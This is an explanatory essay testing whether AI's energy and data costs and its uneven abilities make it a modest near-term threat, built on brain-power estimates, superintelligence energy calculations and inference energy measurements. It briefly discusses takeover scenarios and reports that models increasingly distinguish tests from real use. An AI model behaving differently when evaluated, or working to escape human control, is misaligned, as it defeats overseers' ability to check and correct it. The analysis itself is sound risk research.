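# Do the limits of current AI make it a modest near-term threat? Human cognition, energy, data and danger

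## The claim that AI's limits make it a modest threat

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things for which people use their minds, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or proving a theorem. The systems that draw most attention today are general-purpose, so the same program can hold a conversation, write computer code and work through a physics problem. Researchers, officials and commentators disagree about how dangerous these systems are and how soon they might become more so. Some sceptics argue that present systems reproduce only part of human thinking, and need far more electricity and data than a person to do it, so people should expect little danger from them in the next few years. Others reply that a machine can do damage without thinking as people do, or as efficiently, and that its abilities may exceed anyone's estimate of them.

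### Language models and agents

Most of the dispute is about language models. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training is the one-time process that uses data to set the model's internal numbers, called weights. *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* (Agoston, 2024) describes a simple version in which the weights start out random. The training program hides some words in a large body of text, has the model guess them, and adjusts the weights until the guesses come out right. The models behind chatbots work on the same principle, but they mostly learn by predicting the next token rather than a hidden one.

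Inference means running a trained model to answer a question or do a task. Developers train a model once, but inference happens every time somebody uses it, so the energy used in training doesn't show how much energy an answer takes.

An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps, for example by searching the web, running programs or sending messages. It depends on a harness, the software around the model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Agents matter for questions of danger because their mistakes can do direct harm, such as deleting files, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it.

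### The argument in five steps

Writers seldom set the sceptical argument out in full. Put in order, it runs:

1. Present AI reproduces only some of the functions of the human mind.
2. It does so at a much greater cost in energy and data.
3. These limits will not go away soon.
4. Serious danger requires what AI lacks.
5. So the danger from AI in the near term is modest.

Step 1 has plenty of support, including from people who build these systems. Critics speak of "jagged intelligence", meaning that models do very well on some problems and fail on others that look similar. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", as quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Researchers have also compared models with people one mental ability at a time, with uneven results. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Brain-inspired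 energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, arguing that no AI model even attempts the "dynamical thinking" at the core of biological intelligence.

For step 2, the same paper puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts, less than a millionth of what the world's largest supercomputer uses. Agoston writes that a model trains on about 3 billion words, while an average child learns to speak from about 3,000 times fewer.

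Step 3 is a forecast about engineering. *What, Me Worry?* (2015), by the physicist Krauss, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), by Stiefel and Coggan, base it on calculations of the power a machine mind would draw. Chiel and colleagues similarly argue that the superintelligence in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, is "very likely physically impossible" on current chip designs and on energy grounds alone. The qualification about current chip designs matters because much of their paper lists ways to reduce AI's energy use by borrowing from biology, including sparser connections between units and training on less data, and step 3 weakens if those ideas work.

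Step 4 has its own defenders and critics, but people who rely on it often leave it unstated. *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, by the roboticist Winfield (2019), is a typical example. Winfield thinks human-level AI is a distant prospect and lists what would have to happen before AI threatened humanity. People would have to build an AI equal to humans. The AI would have to come to understand fully how it works, improve itself into a superintelligence, and begin, by accident or malice, to consume resources. People would then have to fail to pull the plug. Winfield judges this sequence improbable. That may be right, since requiring many conditions makes an outcome less likely, but it limits only the dangers that depend on those conditions. A criminal could use a chatbot's help to do harm without any of the five being met.

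A newer version of the argument drops much of step 1. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion column, opens with OpenAI's models solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow, in 88 hours. It argues that intelligence alone does not give anyone power over the world. Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4 per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. According to the column, AI does best where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics, and worse where results come slowly, as in curing cancer. That seems right, but it is more reassuring about some threats than others. Breaking into a computer network also gives fast, clear feedback, and it does not depend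 on making a material like uranium.

### How much power a brain uses

Step 2 compares machines with brains, so we need to know how much energy a brain uses. A watt is a rate of energy use. A watt-hour is the energy used at one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules; a ten-watt bulb uses one in six minutes. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) compares the energy used by a brain with that used to train BERT, an early language model. A thousand kilowatt-hours, or a million watt-hours, would power a brain for six years or cover 80 hours of training for BERT on 64 graphics processors.

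Krauss puts the brain's power use at 10 watts, Stiefel and Coggan at 12, and Chiel and colleagues at 20. The common method assigns the brain a fifth of the whole body's energy use, and much of the spread comes from using different figures for the body. Scientific American's *Does Thinking Really Hard Burn More Calories?* starts from a resting body that burns 1,300 kilocalories a day, about 63 watts, and arrives at 12.6 watts for the brain. Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* calculates 20 watts from a typical adult's 100 watts, and 23 from a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day. The diet-based figure is probably too high, because the one-fifth share describes people at rest and a day's food also fuels movement.

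Brains also differ in size. For *You're a Dim Bulb* (2006), Zimmer asked Bill Leonard, an expert on human brain evolution, about the 10-watt figure. Leonard replied that 10 watts would support a brain of about 1,000 grams, at the low end of the modern range, and that an average brain would need about 15 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 watts, for a brain of 1,350 grams. Some estimates cover only part of the brain. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* puts the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, at about 249 kilocalories a day, or 12 watts. So "12 watts" can describe either a whole brain in a body that uses little energy or the cortex alone.

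It is harder to say how much of that power goes to thinking. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, point out that 20 watts is the fuel available to the brain. They estimate that computation in the cortex uses about 0.2 watts and that long-distance signalling uses more than twenty times as much. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, reports a newer model in which computing and communication together use about 3 watts. According to *The restless brain*, a mental task often adds less than 5 per cent to the brain's baseline energy use. An hour of hard thinking therefore uses 12 to 20 watt-hours if we count everything the brain consumes, and about one watt-hour or less if we count only the increase.

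Whether the brain runs on 12 or 20 watts hardly matters to the sceptical argument, since the figures differ by less than a factor of two and the alleged gap between brain and machine is a factor of a million or more. The choice of what to compare with the brain matters a good deal. The commentator Powell, in *Condensed energy and channeled brute force*, divides the 50 megawatts of a mid-sized data centre by 20 watts and gets 2.5 million brains. But a data centre can serve a great many people at once, so the ratio measures the size of the installation, not the energy used per answer. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* acknowledges that comparing a brain and a computer on exactly the same task is much more difficult.

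### Two senses of "simulating cognition"

Sceptics sometimes describe AI as a simulation of human thinking. This can mean a computer model that reproduces the brain's cells and signals, or a system that produces the same results as a brain by any method. Winfield gives an example of each. Simulating the nervous system of a tiny worm with 302 neurons takes, by Winfield's estimate, about 2,000 times as much energy as the living worm uses. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was built to find good moves, not to model Lee's brain, and used around 50,000 times as much energy as Lee over a two-hour match.

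In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) replied to Krauss with the everyday example of sorting a list. A person takes about an hour to put a thousand names in alphabetical order, while a computer takes microseconds because it uses a compact procedure very different from the person's slow deliberation. The computer also uses far less energy. A laptop processor drawing 150 watts uses 0.15 joules even in a full millisecond, while a 12-watt brain uses about 43,000 joules in an hour.

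Sandberg concludes that the brain's energy use proves only that systems of that efficiency can exist, and that other systems might do the same mental work with far less energy. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must still do the same amount of computation. Sorting a list of names is a counterexample, but it is one narrow task and does not show whether planning or scientific judgement has similar shortcuts.

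This ambiguity affects step 1, which could be a claim about mechanism or about results. The claim about mechanism is clearly true. Chiel and colleagues list features of living brains that AI networks leave out, from the branching shapes of neurons to the glial cells that support them. But we can't infer from the absence of glial cells whether a model can write a convincing fraudulent email. Step 1 is relevant to danger only if it is about results, and then someone has to check it task by task.

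### Three different conclusions

Step 5 could mean that superintelligence will not arrive soon, that AI will not take control from humans soon, or that AI will not do serious harm soon. "Soon" is also vague. Winfield rules out robots smarter than humans by 2029, 2039 or 2049, while Stiefel and Coggan speak of the foreseeable future.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. Limits on energy, data and mental range are relevant evidence against its early arrival, and steps 1 to 3, if they hold, would be enough to rule that out. Ruling out a takeover would also require showing that no weaker system, or large group of weaker systems, could gain control, or that people would notice and stop the attempt. Ruling out serious harm would require examining the abilities AI already has, and those it will probably gain, and showing that none is enough to cause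 major damage through criminal use or a malfunction. The cost of electricity has little effect on that risk, except where attackers can't afford it.

Some writers doubt the most dramatic forecasts about AI but still consider it dangerous. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to improve itself at explosive speed. The reviewer thinks shortages of energy and data will prevent the explosion, but expects AI to outsmart humans before long and largely shares Aschenbrenner's worries about security. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* is sceptical of all talk of superintelligence, but still warns that AI "needs no ambitions of its own to cause major harm", since an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can be enough.

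Winfield's essay says that worry about superintelligent AI distracts people from real dangers, including bioterrorism, but existing AI may add to that danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

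### The opposing warning

More than 100 experts contributed to that assessment, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned that AI systems are gaining abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to judge. They call this an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Testing models before release helps only partly, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and testers could miss a dangerous ability.

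According to the warning, AI may also need only some abilities to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues agree with the sceptics that AI's abilities are uneven. Leading systems in early 2026 could answer expert-level science questions and still struggle to count the objects in a picture. But people were using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and a scam doesn't require AI that counts well. The warning also doesn't assume that progress must continue. Bengio and colleagues think that between 2026 and 2030 it could slow because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

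## Calculations of the energy a machine mind would need

Forecasts that energy will hold AI back for a long time rest largely on a few back-of-the-envelope calculations. In most of them, someone estimates how much computing a human brain does, looks up how much electricity a computer uses for that much computing, and compares the result with what power stations can supply. Engineers can measure the electricity, but nobody can yet measure the brain's computing, and estimates of it differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. The answers for a single human-level mind therefore range from about 12 kilowatts, roughly what a few electric ovens draw, to tens of terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts).

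### Krauss's 120 years

Krauss wrote in 2015 that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity was using. Krauss assumed the brain uses 10 watts, so the computer would need about a trillion times as much power. The number of calculations a computer could do per watt had been doubling about every three years. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 40 doublings, or 120 years.

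Sandberg objected to Krauss's doubling time. Under Koomey's law, a historical trend in computing, efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, so 40 doublings would take 63 years. But the trend seems to have slowed since. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list three generations of Nvidia AI systems whose operations per watt rose almost fivefold between 2017 and 2023, or one doubling every 2.6 years. For those years, at least, Krauss's rate was closer to the actual one than Sandberg's.

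The estimate depends more on the target power than on the rate of improvement. Krauss's 120 years is the time until a machine could run on 10 watts, as a brain does, but a machine mind does not need to be that efficient. A mid-sized data centre can draw 50 megawatts. Getting from 10 terawatts down to 50 megawatts requires fewer than 18 doublings of efficiency, which would take 53 years at Krauss's rate and 28 at the rate Sandberg cites.

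The starting figure of 10 terawatts is also doubtful, and Krauss didn't explain where it came from. Sandberg worked out how much computing it would power. An average computer of the time used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 10²² on the better graphics processors. Most published estimates of the brain's computing are lower, and the median of one collection that Sandberg cites is 10¹⁸. Sandberg also mentions a graphics processor, the Titan X. Enough of them together could do 10¹⁸ operations a second on about 40 megawatts. By that estimate, a large data centre could already have powered the machine with those chips, without any doublings.

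Sandberg also had a simpler check. Graphics processors drawing around a hundred watts could already transcribe speech fairly well. If a computer needed 10 terawatts to match a whole brain, one of those processors would be equivalent to a hundred-billionth of a brain, and understanding speech surely uses more of the brain than that.

Krauss concluded from the physics only that thinking computers would need a very different design and would not compete with consciousness soon. The essay's broader lack of worry rests on a separate argument, that people can end their partnership with a machine when it does more harm than good. Krauss still advised caution about giving machines a role in commanding modern weapons.

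### The Blue Brain calculation

Stiefel and Coggan begin with the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which has been building a computer model of a mouse brain that includes details of its molecules, cells and circuits. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and the computer needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of the tissue's activity.

A whole mouse brain has about ten times as many neurons, so Stiefel and Coggan scale the power up to 2.7 megawatts. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, which raises the figure to 2.7 gigawatts, the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. That machine would still take eight hours to produce one second of thought. To keep pace with a living brain, it would have to run about 30,000 times faster, and they assume it would then draw 30,000 times as much power.

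They combine these figures in an equation:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

Here E_ASI is the power that an artificial superintelligence would need, and E_brain is the power of one human brain, 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same work, which they put at 2.7 × 10¹³. G is the number of human brains that the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. They set s at 3 because writers often suppose that a superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to apes, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one.

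If G is 8 billion, the population of the world, the power required is 7.78 × 10²⁴ watts. If G is 1, it is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is still some 800 times the roughly 1.2 × 10¹² watts that the United States could generate in February 2022.

The paper miscalculates f by taking 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts as 9 × 10⁸, when the ratio is 2.25 × 10⁸. Multiplying the correct ratio by the 28,800 seconds in eight hours makes f about 6.5 × 10¹², roughly a quarter of the published value. The two results fall to 1.9 × 10²⁴ and 2.3 × 10¹⁴ watts. The smaller is still about 190 times American capacity, so the conclusion still holds.

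The result is less robust to changes in the other inputs. In a preprint of the paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, G was 8 million. Stiefel and Coggan reasoned that about 1 per cent of people do the planning and coordinating for everybody, and spend a tenth of their lives on it. In the published paper they count all 8 billion people, which multiplies the answer by a thousand. They also say that a group's mental output is not the sum of its members' outputs, but they still multiply by the number of members.

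The preprint's lower estimate also included a saving that the published one leaves out. Stiefel and Coggan say that a looser imitation of the brain, without precise biological detail, might use a thousandth of the energy. In the published paper, they say this would reduce the problem but not solve it. With f corrected, however, the saving brings the one-brain machine down to 230 gigawatts, about a fifth of American generating capacity.

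The energy needed also depends on the hardware. According to the paper's figures, the supercomputer Frontier did about 15 times as many operations per joule as the Blue Brain machine. The table applies these changes to a mind three times as capable as one human.

| Changes to the calculation | Power needed | Multiple of US capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 970 terawatts | 810 |
| Correct f | 230 terawatts | 190 |
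| Correct f, use hardware as efficient as Frontier | 16 terawatts | 13 |
| Correct f, leave out the fine biological detail | 0.23 terawatts | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.016 terawatts | 0.01 |

The last row comes to 16 gigawatts, an enormous load for one machine, but one a country could supply. The version with 8 billion brains stays out of reach, because even after all three changes it needs about a hundred million times American generating capacity. If superintelligence means a machine that reproduces the thinking of every living person at once, brain cell by brain cell, and then triples it, Stiefel and Coggan are right that nobody will build one on silicon chips.

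### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

The brain's 12-watt power use doesn't affect the final answer, because Stiefel and Coggan divide the simulation's power by 12 watts to get f, then multiply f by 12 watts in the equation. The result is the power needed to run Blue Brain's software for 100 billion neurons in real time, about 78 terawatts, multiplied by G and s. The calculation therefore gives the power needed to copy a brain by one particular method. To treat this as the power needed for intelligence, Stiefel and Coggan explicitly assume that a machine can be as intelligent as a person only if it carries out computation of the same magnitude and complexity.

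They support the premise by comparing a car with an ox, which are very different but do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. Physics fixes that work, but nothing similar fixes the amount of computation needed to get an answer. To put a thousand names in order, a program could compare each name with every other, which takes about 500,000 comparisons. It could also sort small groups and merge them, which takes about 10,000 and produces the same list.

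In the reply to Krauss, Sandberg uses the example of sorting to argue that the energy a task requires depends on the level at which a system carries it out. For much of human thinking, Sandberg suggests, a machine might need to process only the higher-level ideas and could skip the billions of neural firings underneath.

Even somebody who wants to imitate neurons may be able to save energy. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich devised a model that takes 13. Sandberg thinks it may be good enough to reproduce the right behaviour, in which case the energy needed would fall about a hundredfold. Chips designed for a single kind of calculation could reduce it by another factor of ten to a hundred.

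Stiefel and Coggan anticipate some of this. They argue that clever programs succeed only in narrow domains because they are not robust, flexible or adaptable, and that real intelligence includes agency and the ability to adapt. They also think the Blue Brain simulation leaves out too much, including some of the computing in a neuron's branches and in the chemical networks inside cells. If those details matter to thought, a copy of the brain would need even more energy than their equation gives.

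The first defence makes the premise very hard to test. Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in any limited domain, including writing text, as proof of human-like intelligence. But every AI system so far has run on a tiny fraction of 78 terawatts. Wherever AI already does a task as well as people, it does so without the computation that their method would assign to a brain. Their premise could still be true of abilities that AI lacks, but it can't be true of intellectual work in general.

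Stiefel and Coggan invited other researchers to suggest new terms for their equation, but nobody appears to have published a direct reply. Others continue to make similar arguments. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), for example, argues from an efficiency gap of 10⁵ that the way to reach human-level AI is through new kinds of computing, perhaps closer to biochemistry than to digital logic. That gap is about 65 million times smaller than the corrected f. It may still be a good reason to look for better hardware, but it doesn't show that present hardware can't reach human-level AI by using more energy.

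### The physical minimum

Physics does set a floor under the energy cost of ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release a minimum amount of heat:

E_min = k T ln 2

The Boltzmann constant, k, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The floor exists because erasure turns two possible states into one, which reduces disorder. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as is lost, in the form of heat.

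At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the formula gives about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. Sandberg gives 1.3 × 10⁻²¹, which would result from mistakenly using the base-10 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm. With the corrected figure, a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second, rather than Sandberg's 1.6 × 10²². *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives about 7 × 10²¹, which agrees with the correction.

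The error makes little difference to Sandberg's case, and correcting it strengthens a concession in it. A computer that ran a separate Hodgkin–Huxley model for each of the brain's roughly 800 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, would do 1.2 million operations a second per synapse. At 20 watts and body temperature, Landauer's limit allows about 8 million bit erasures a second per synapse, or seven per operation. Computer arithmetic normally erases more than that, so no conventional computer could simulate a brain in this much detail on a brain's power supply. Sandberg concludes that synapses are fairly efficient. But this is again a limit on copying a brain, and it applies only to a machine restricted to 20 watts.

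How close the brain comes to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, depends on what counts as an erasure. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates that the brain performs at most 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and counts each as erasing 128 bits, as if it were a high-precision calculation on a digital computer. The minimum power is then 2.37 watts. Since the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, it would be using only 1.26 times the minimum.

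Sandberg instead used a study of simple model neurons that lose about one bit of information each time they fire. With 100 billion neurons firing about once a second, the whole brain would need at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, after the same correction. By that measure, the brain uses nearly 10¹¹ times the minimum. Both calculations apply the same law, but their minimums differ by a factor of about eight billion. There is little reason to think that neurons do 128-bit arithmetic, so the first result is weak evidence that evolution has reached the limit. The second depends on a very simple model of a neuron, and Sandberg calls the resulting bound very weak.

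This limit also comes up in arguments about the danger of AI. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an online essay, disputes the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity. It argues that brains are already efficient for conventional computing, so a machine could not think vastly better on the same resources, and that this substantially weakens Yudkowsky's case. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes a supporting claim, that reliably erasing a bit takes around 50 times Landauer's minimum energy. According to this rebuttal, the formula behind the claim comes from a passage that makes a temporary assumption.

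A reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* makes the more basic objection that the essay compares a brain with a machine on equivalent hardware, even though people can keep adding hardware to an AI system and cannot enlarge a brain in the same way. This seems right, because even if brains were perfectly efficient, that would limit only how much thinking a machine could do per watt. The number of watts would still depend on how much people spent and built.

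The energy limit is a stronger argument against extreme forms of superintelligence. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, and finds no physical reason why an ordinary commercial device could not do as many. But Takahashi concludes that conventional digital computers would need a lot of energy to far exceed human performance. Reversible computing, which does not erase information, could avoid the limit, though nobody knows when it will be practical.

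None of this is likely to matter much for the next few years. The switches in the computers that Takahashi describes used about 10⁻¹⁷ joules each, a few thousand times the minimum set by Landauer's limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats that limit as a conceptual yardstick, "far beyond current hardware", and says efficiency comparisons are meaningful only if researchers fix the task and state what they are counting.

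### How much computing a brain does

The most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computing power is Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many floating-point operations per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a brain can do. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

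Carlsmith most trusts the method of counting signals. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He argues that this is also enough to cover the operations that determine whether neurons fire, and probably those needed for learning.

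Another method starts from a task computers already do. A program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories needs about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith guesses what share of the brain does comparable work and how much better the program would have to be to match human sight. The results range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith calls some of these inputs "very made-up", so the agreement between the methods is only mildly reassuring.

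Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough for the task, with less than a 10 per cent chance that it needs more than 10²¹. These estimates take account of the kind of detail that Stiefel and Coggan say simulations leave out. Besides the ordinary firing of neurons, the brain has many ways of sending signals, including some that are chemical and some that involve other cells. Carlsmith accepts that these may matter but expects them to add little to the total, because each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly connected with mental tasks than ordinary firing.

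Multiplying these estimates by Frontier's energy use per operation gives the power needed to run one brain's worth of computing. The last row scales up the Blue Brain machine's 1.46 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, sustained for eight hours, from 10 million neurons to 100 billion.

| Operations a second | Where the estimate comes from | Power at Frontier's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, probably enough | 12 kilowatts |
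| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, top of the main range | 1.2 megawatts |
| 10¹⁸ | Median that Sandberg cites | 12 megawatts |
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 78 megawatts |
| 10²¹ | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, top of their range | 12 gigawatts |
| 4 × 10²³ | Implied by Stiefel and Coggan's figures | 5 terawatts |

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a whole brain differ widely. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that Frontier could in theory already do it, if computing power were all that mattered. The Blue Brain figures imply that emulation would take about 250,000 Frontiers.

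The rows do not all measure the same thing, so a middle row is not a reliable compromise, and none gives the least computing that human-level thought would need. In the summary of the report, Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when only one bridge exists to learn from. Counting its bricks shows that this number is enough for a bridge, but not how few a better design would need. Similarly, a sound estimate of the brain's computing gives an amount that is sufficient for human-level thought. Stiefel and Coggan treat their figure as the amount that is necessary, which no study of the brain alone can establish.

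The low estimates don't prove that human-level AI is close, either. Carlsmith warns that the right software may be extremely hard to create, that computers also need enough memory and fast access to it, and that training a system takes far more computing than running it. If a machine mind could run on 12 kilowatts, power would no longer be an obstacle, but these others would remain. The next section covers the energy that present systems use for each word they produce, which people can measure without first settling how a brain works.

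### The price of a machine worker

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the strongest case that energy will matter even if a machine doesn't have to copy a brain. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI and studied possible successors to the transistor for a doctorate. They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will transform the economy by 2043, which they take to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, set at $25 an hour. One of the ten steps toward this is getting the cost of running such a system below that price.

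They think Carlsmith's central estimate is much too low. They cite an experiment in which researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of a single real neuron, which suggests that simple models underestimate a neuron's computing by a factor of about a thousand. They also argue that a neuron computes all the time, since up to 100 times a second it has to determine whether to fire, and that counting only the firings misses another factor of a hundred. Together, these corrections raise their estimate of the brain's computing to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second.

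At the top of that range, one AGI would need about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, so the system would draw around a gigawatt. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $100,000 an hour. Renting the chips would cost up to $2.5 million an hour, which would have to fall about 100,000-fold to get below $25 an hour.

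They see four ways of closing the gap on energy:

- Cheaper electricity would need something like a sudden success in nuclear fusion, and even that might not help. A hundred million AGIs at a gigawatt each would use 10¹⁷ watts, about as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable.
- More efficient transistors run into a limit on how sharply a transistor can switch on and off at room temperature. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give less than a 1 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold gain by this route by 2043.
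- Better chip layouts could do more with each transistor, but at the recent pace they would bring only a sevenfold gain in 15 years.
- AGI might simply need far less computing than a brain. They find this harder to rule out than the other three.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders see reasons for and against the last possibility. Engineers have seldom matched the efficiency of muscles or photosynthesis, so the first AGIs may be wasteful. On the other hand, the brain of a call-centre worker also has to maintain a sense of smell, athletic reflexes and two visual cortices, which an AI system doing the same job doesn't need. They therefore give a 10 per cent chance to each of ten ranges, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computing to more than a hundred thousand brains' worth. Combined with their forecasts for chips, this gives about a 16 per cent chance of getting below $25 an hour by 2043.

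The result depends heavily on that even spread. About 10 of the 16 percentage points come from the lowest range, where AGI needs 10¹⁶ operations a second or fewer. In that range a tenfold improvement in chips is enough, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give that a 98 per cent chance. So someone confident in Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ could accept everything they say about transistors and fusion and still think this step is almost certain to be passed.

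Allyn-Feuer and Sanders disagree with the premise behind Stiefel and Coggan's equation, although their own estimate of how much computing the brain does is among the highest. They are more than 99 per cent sure that if cheap AGI exists by 2043, it will be because people found a way to make it with far less computing than a brain uses, a shortcut that Stiefel and Coggan rule out.

They agree that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, and they do not conclude that high costs would make it safe. They distinguish dangers that need AI labour in bulk from dangers that need one exceptional act, such as designing a weapon that could kill everyone. For an act needed only once, they write, "cost is irrelevant". Their figures support this. At their highest estimate, a day's electricity for one human-level machine would cost about $2.4 million and a day's rent for the chips about $60 million. That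 is far too expensive for staffing a call centre, but a government or a large company could afford it.

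## Measurements of the energy AI systems use

A language model now uses about as much energy to give a short answer as a brain uses in a minute. An agent can use hundreds of times that much on a long task, and training a large model takes as much energy as thousands of brains use from birth to age 20. Even these gaps are far smaller than the trillionfold difference Krauss assumed.

### Energy per word

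In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) compared the energy people and language models use to produce a word. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp estimated the models' energy use from published measurements of 12 language models running on ordinary Nvidia data-centre chips, assuming that a word takes two tokens. The models used distinctly less energy per word than the brain.

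This result depends on counting all the brain's energy use as energy used for speech. While somebody talks, the brain is also regulating the body and processing sights and sounds. Olin-Ammentorp includes this activity because a person can't switch it off, which is reasonable for measuring the energy needed to have a person do the job. But if we count only the extra energy for a mental task, which often adds less than 5 per cent to the brain's energy use, a spoken word takes 0.3 joules or less, and the brain is probably more efficient than the AI system.

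A spoken word may also not be worth the same as a generated one. People talk fast when they already know what they want to say, but somebody who spends an hour writing a careful page of 250 words uses 20 watt-hours of brain energy, or 288 joules per word. A small model's fluent paragraph, meanwhile, may be wrong or useless. Olin-Ammentorp did not test whether the people's and models' words served the same purpose.

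The measurements covered open models, which anyone can download, and counted only the energy used by the graphics chips. For commercial systems, the best collection of figures is *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates adjusted to count the same parts of the system. Its reference value for a short chat answer is 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,200 joules. Such an answer is 250 to 500 tokens long, so at two tokens per word it uses 5 to 10 joules per word. That range includes the brain's 6 joules per word, so neither is clearly more efficient.

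The low figures for machines also depend on having many users at once. To produce a token, a chip has to load the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same load to serve several requests together, a practice called batching. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula:

E(b) ≈ (mb + k) / b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy of loading the weights, and m is the extra energy for each request. A token takes m + k with one request in the batch and m + k/100 with a hundred. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates 1.6 watt-hours per query for commercial models on shared chips, compared with 5.9 to 10.3 for open models on a single Mac Studio that handled one request at a time. The models differed as well as the machines, so batching may not explain the whole gap.

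### Energy per prompt

Google has published the most detailed measurement by a company. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power drawn by the machines that run the Gemini chatbot, added the cooling and other overheads of the data centres, and divided the total by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much energy as a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds.

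To get that median, Elsworth and colleagues calculated an average for each model, ranked the models by it, and took the average of the model that served the middle prompt. The figure therefore describes a typical model rather than the full range of prompts, some of which use far more energy. It also leaves out training, the networks outside Google's data centres and the user's device.

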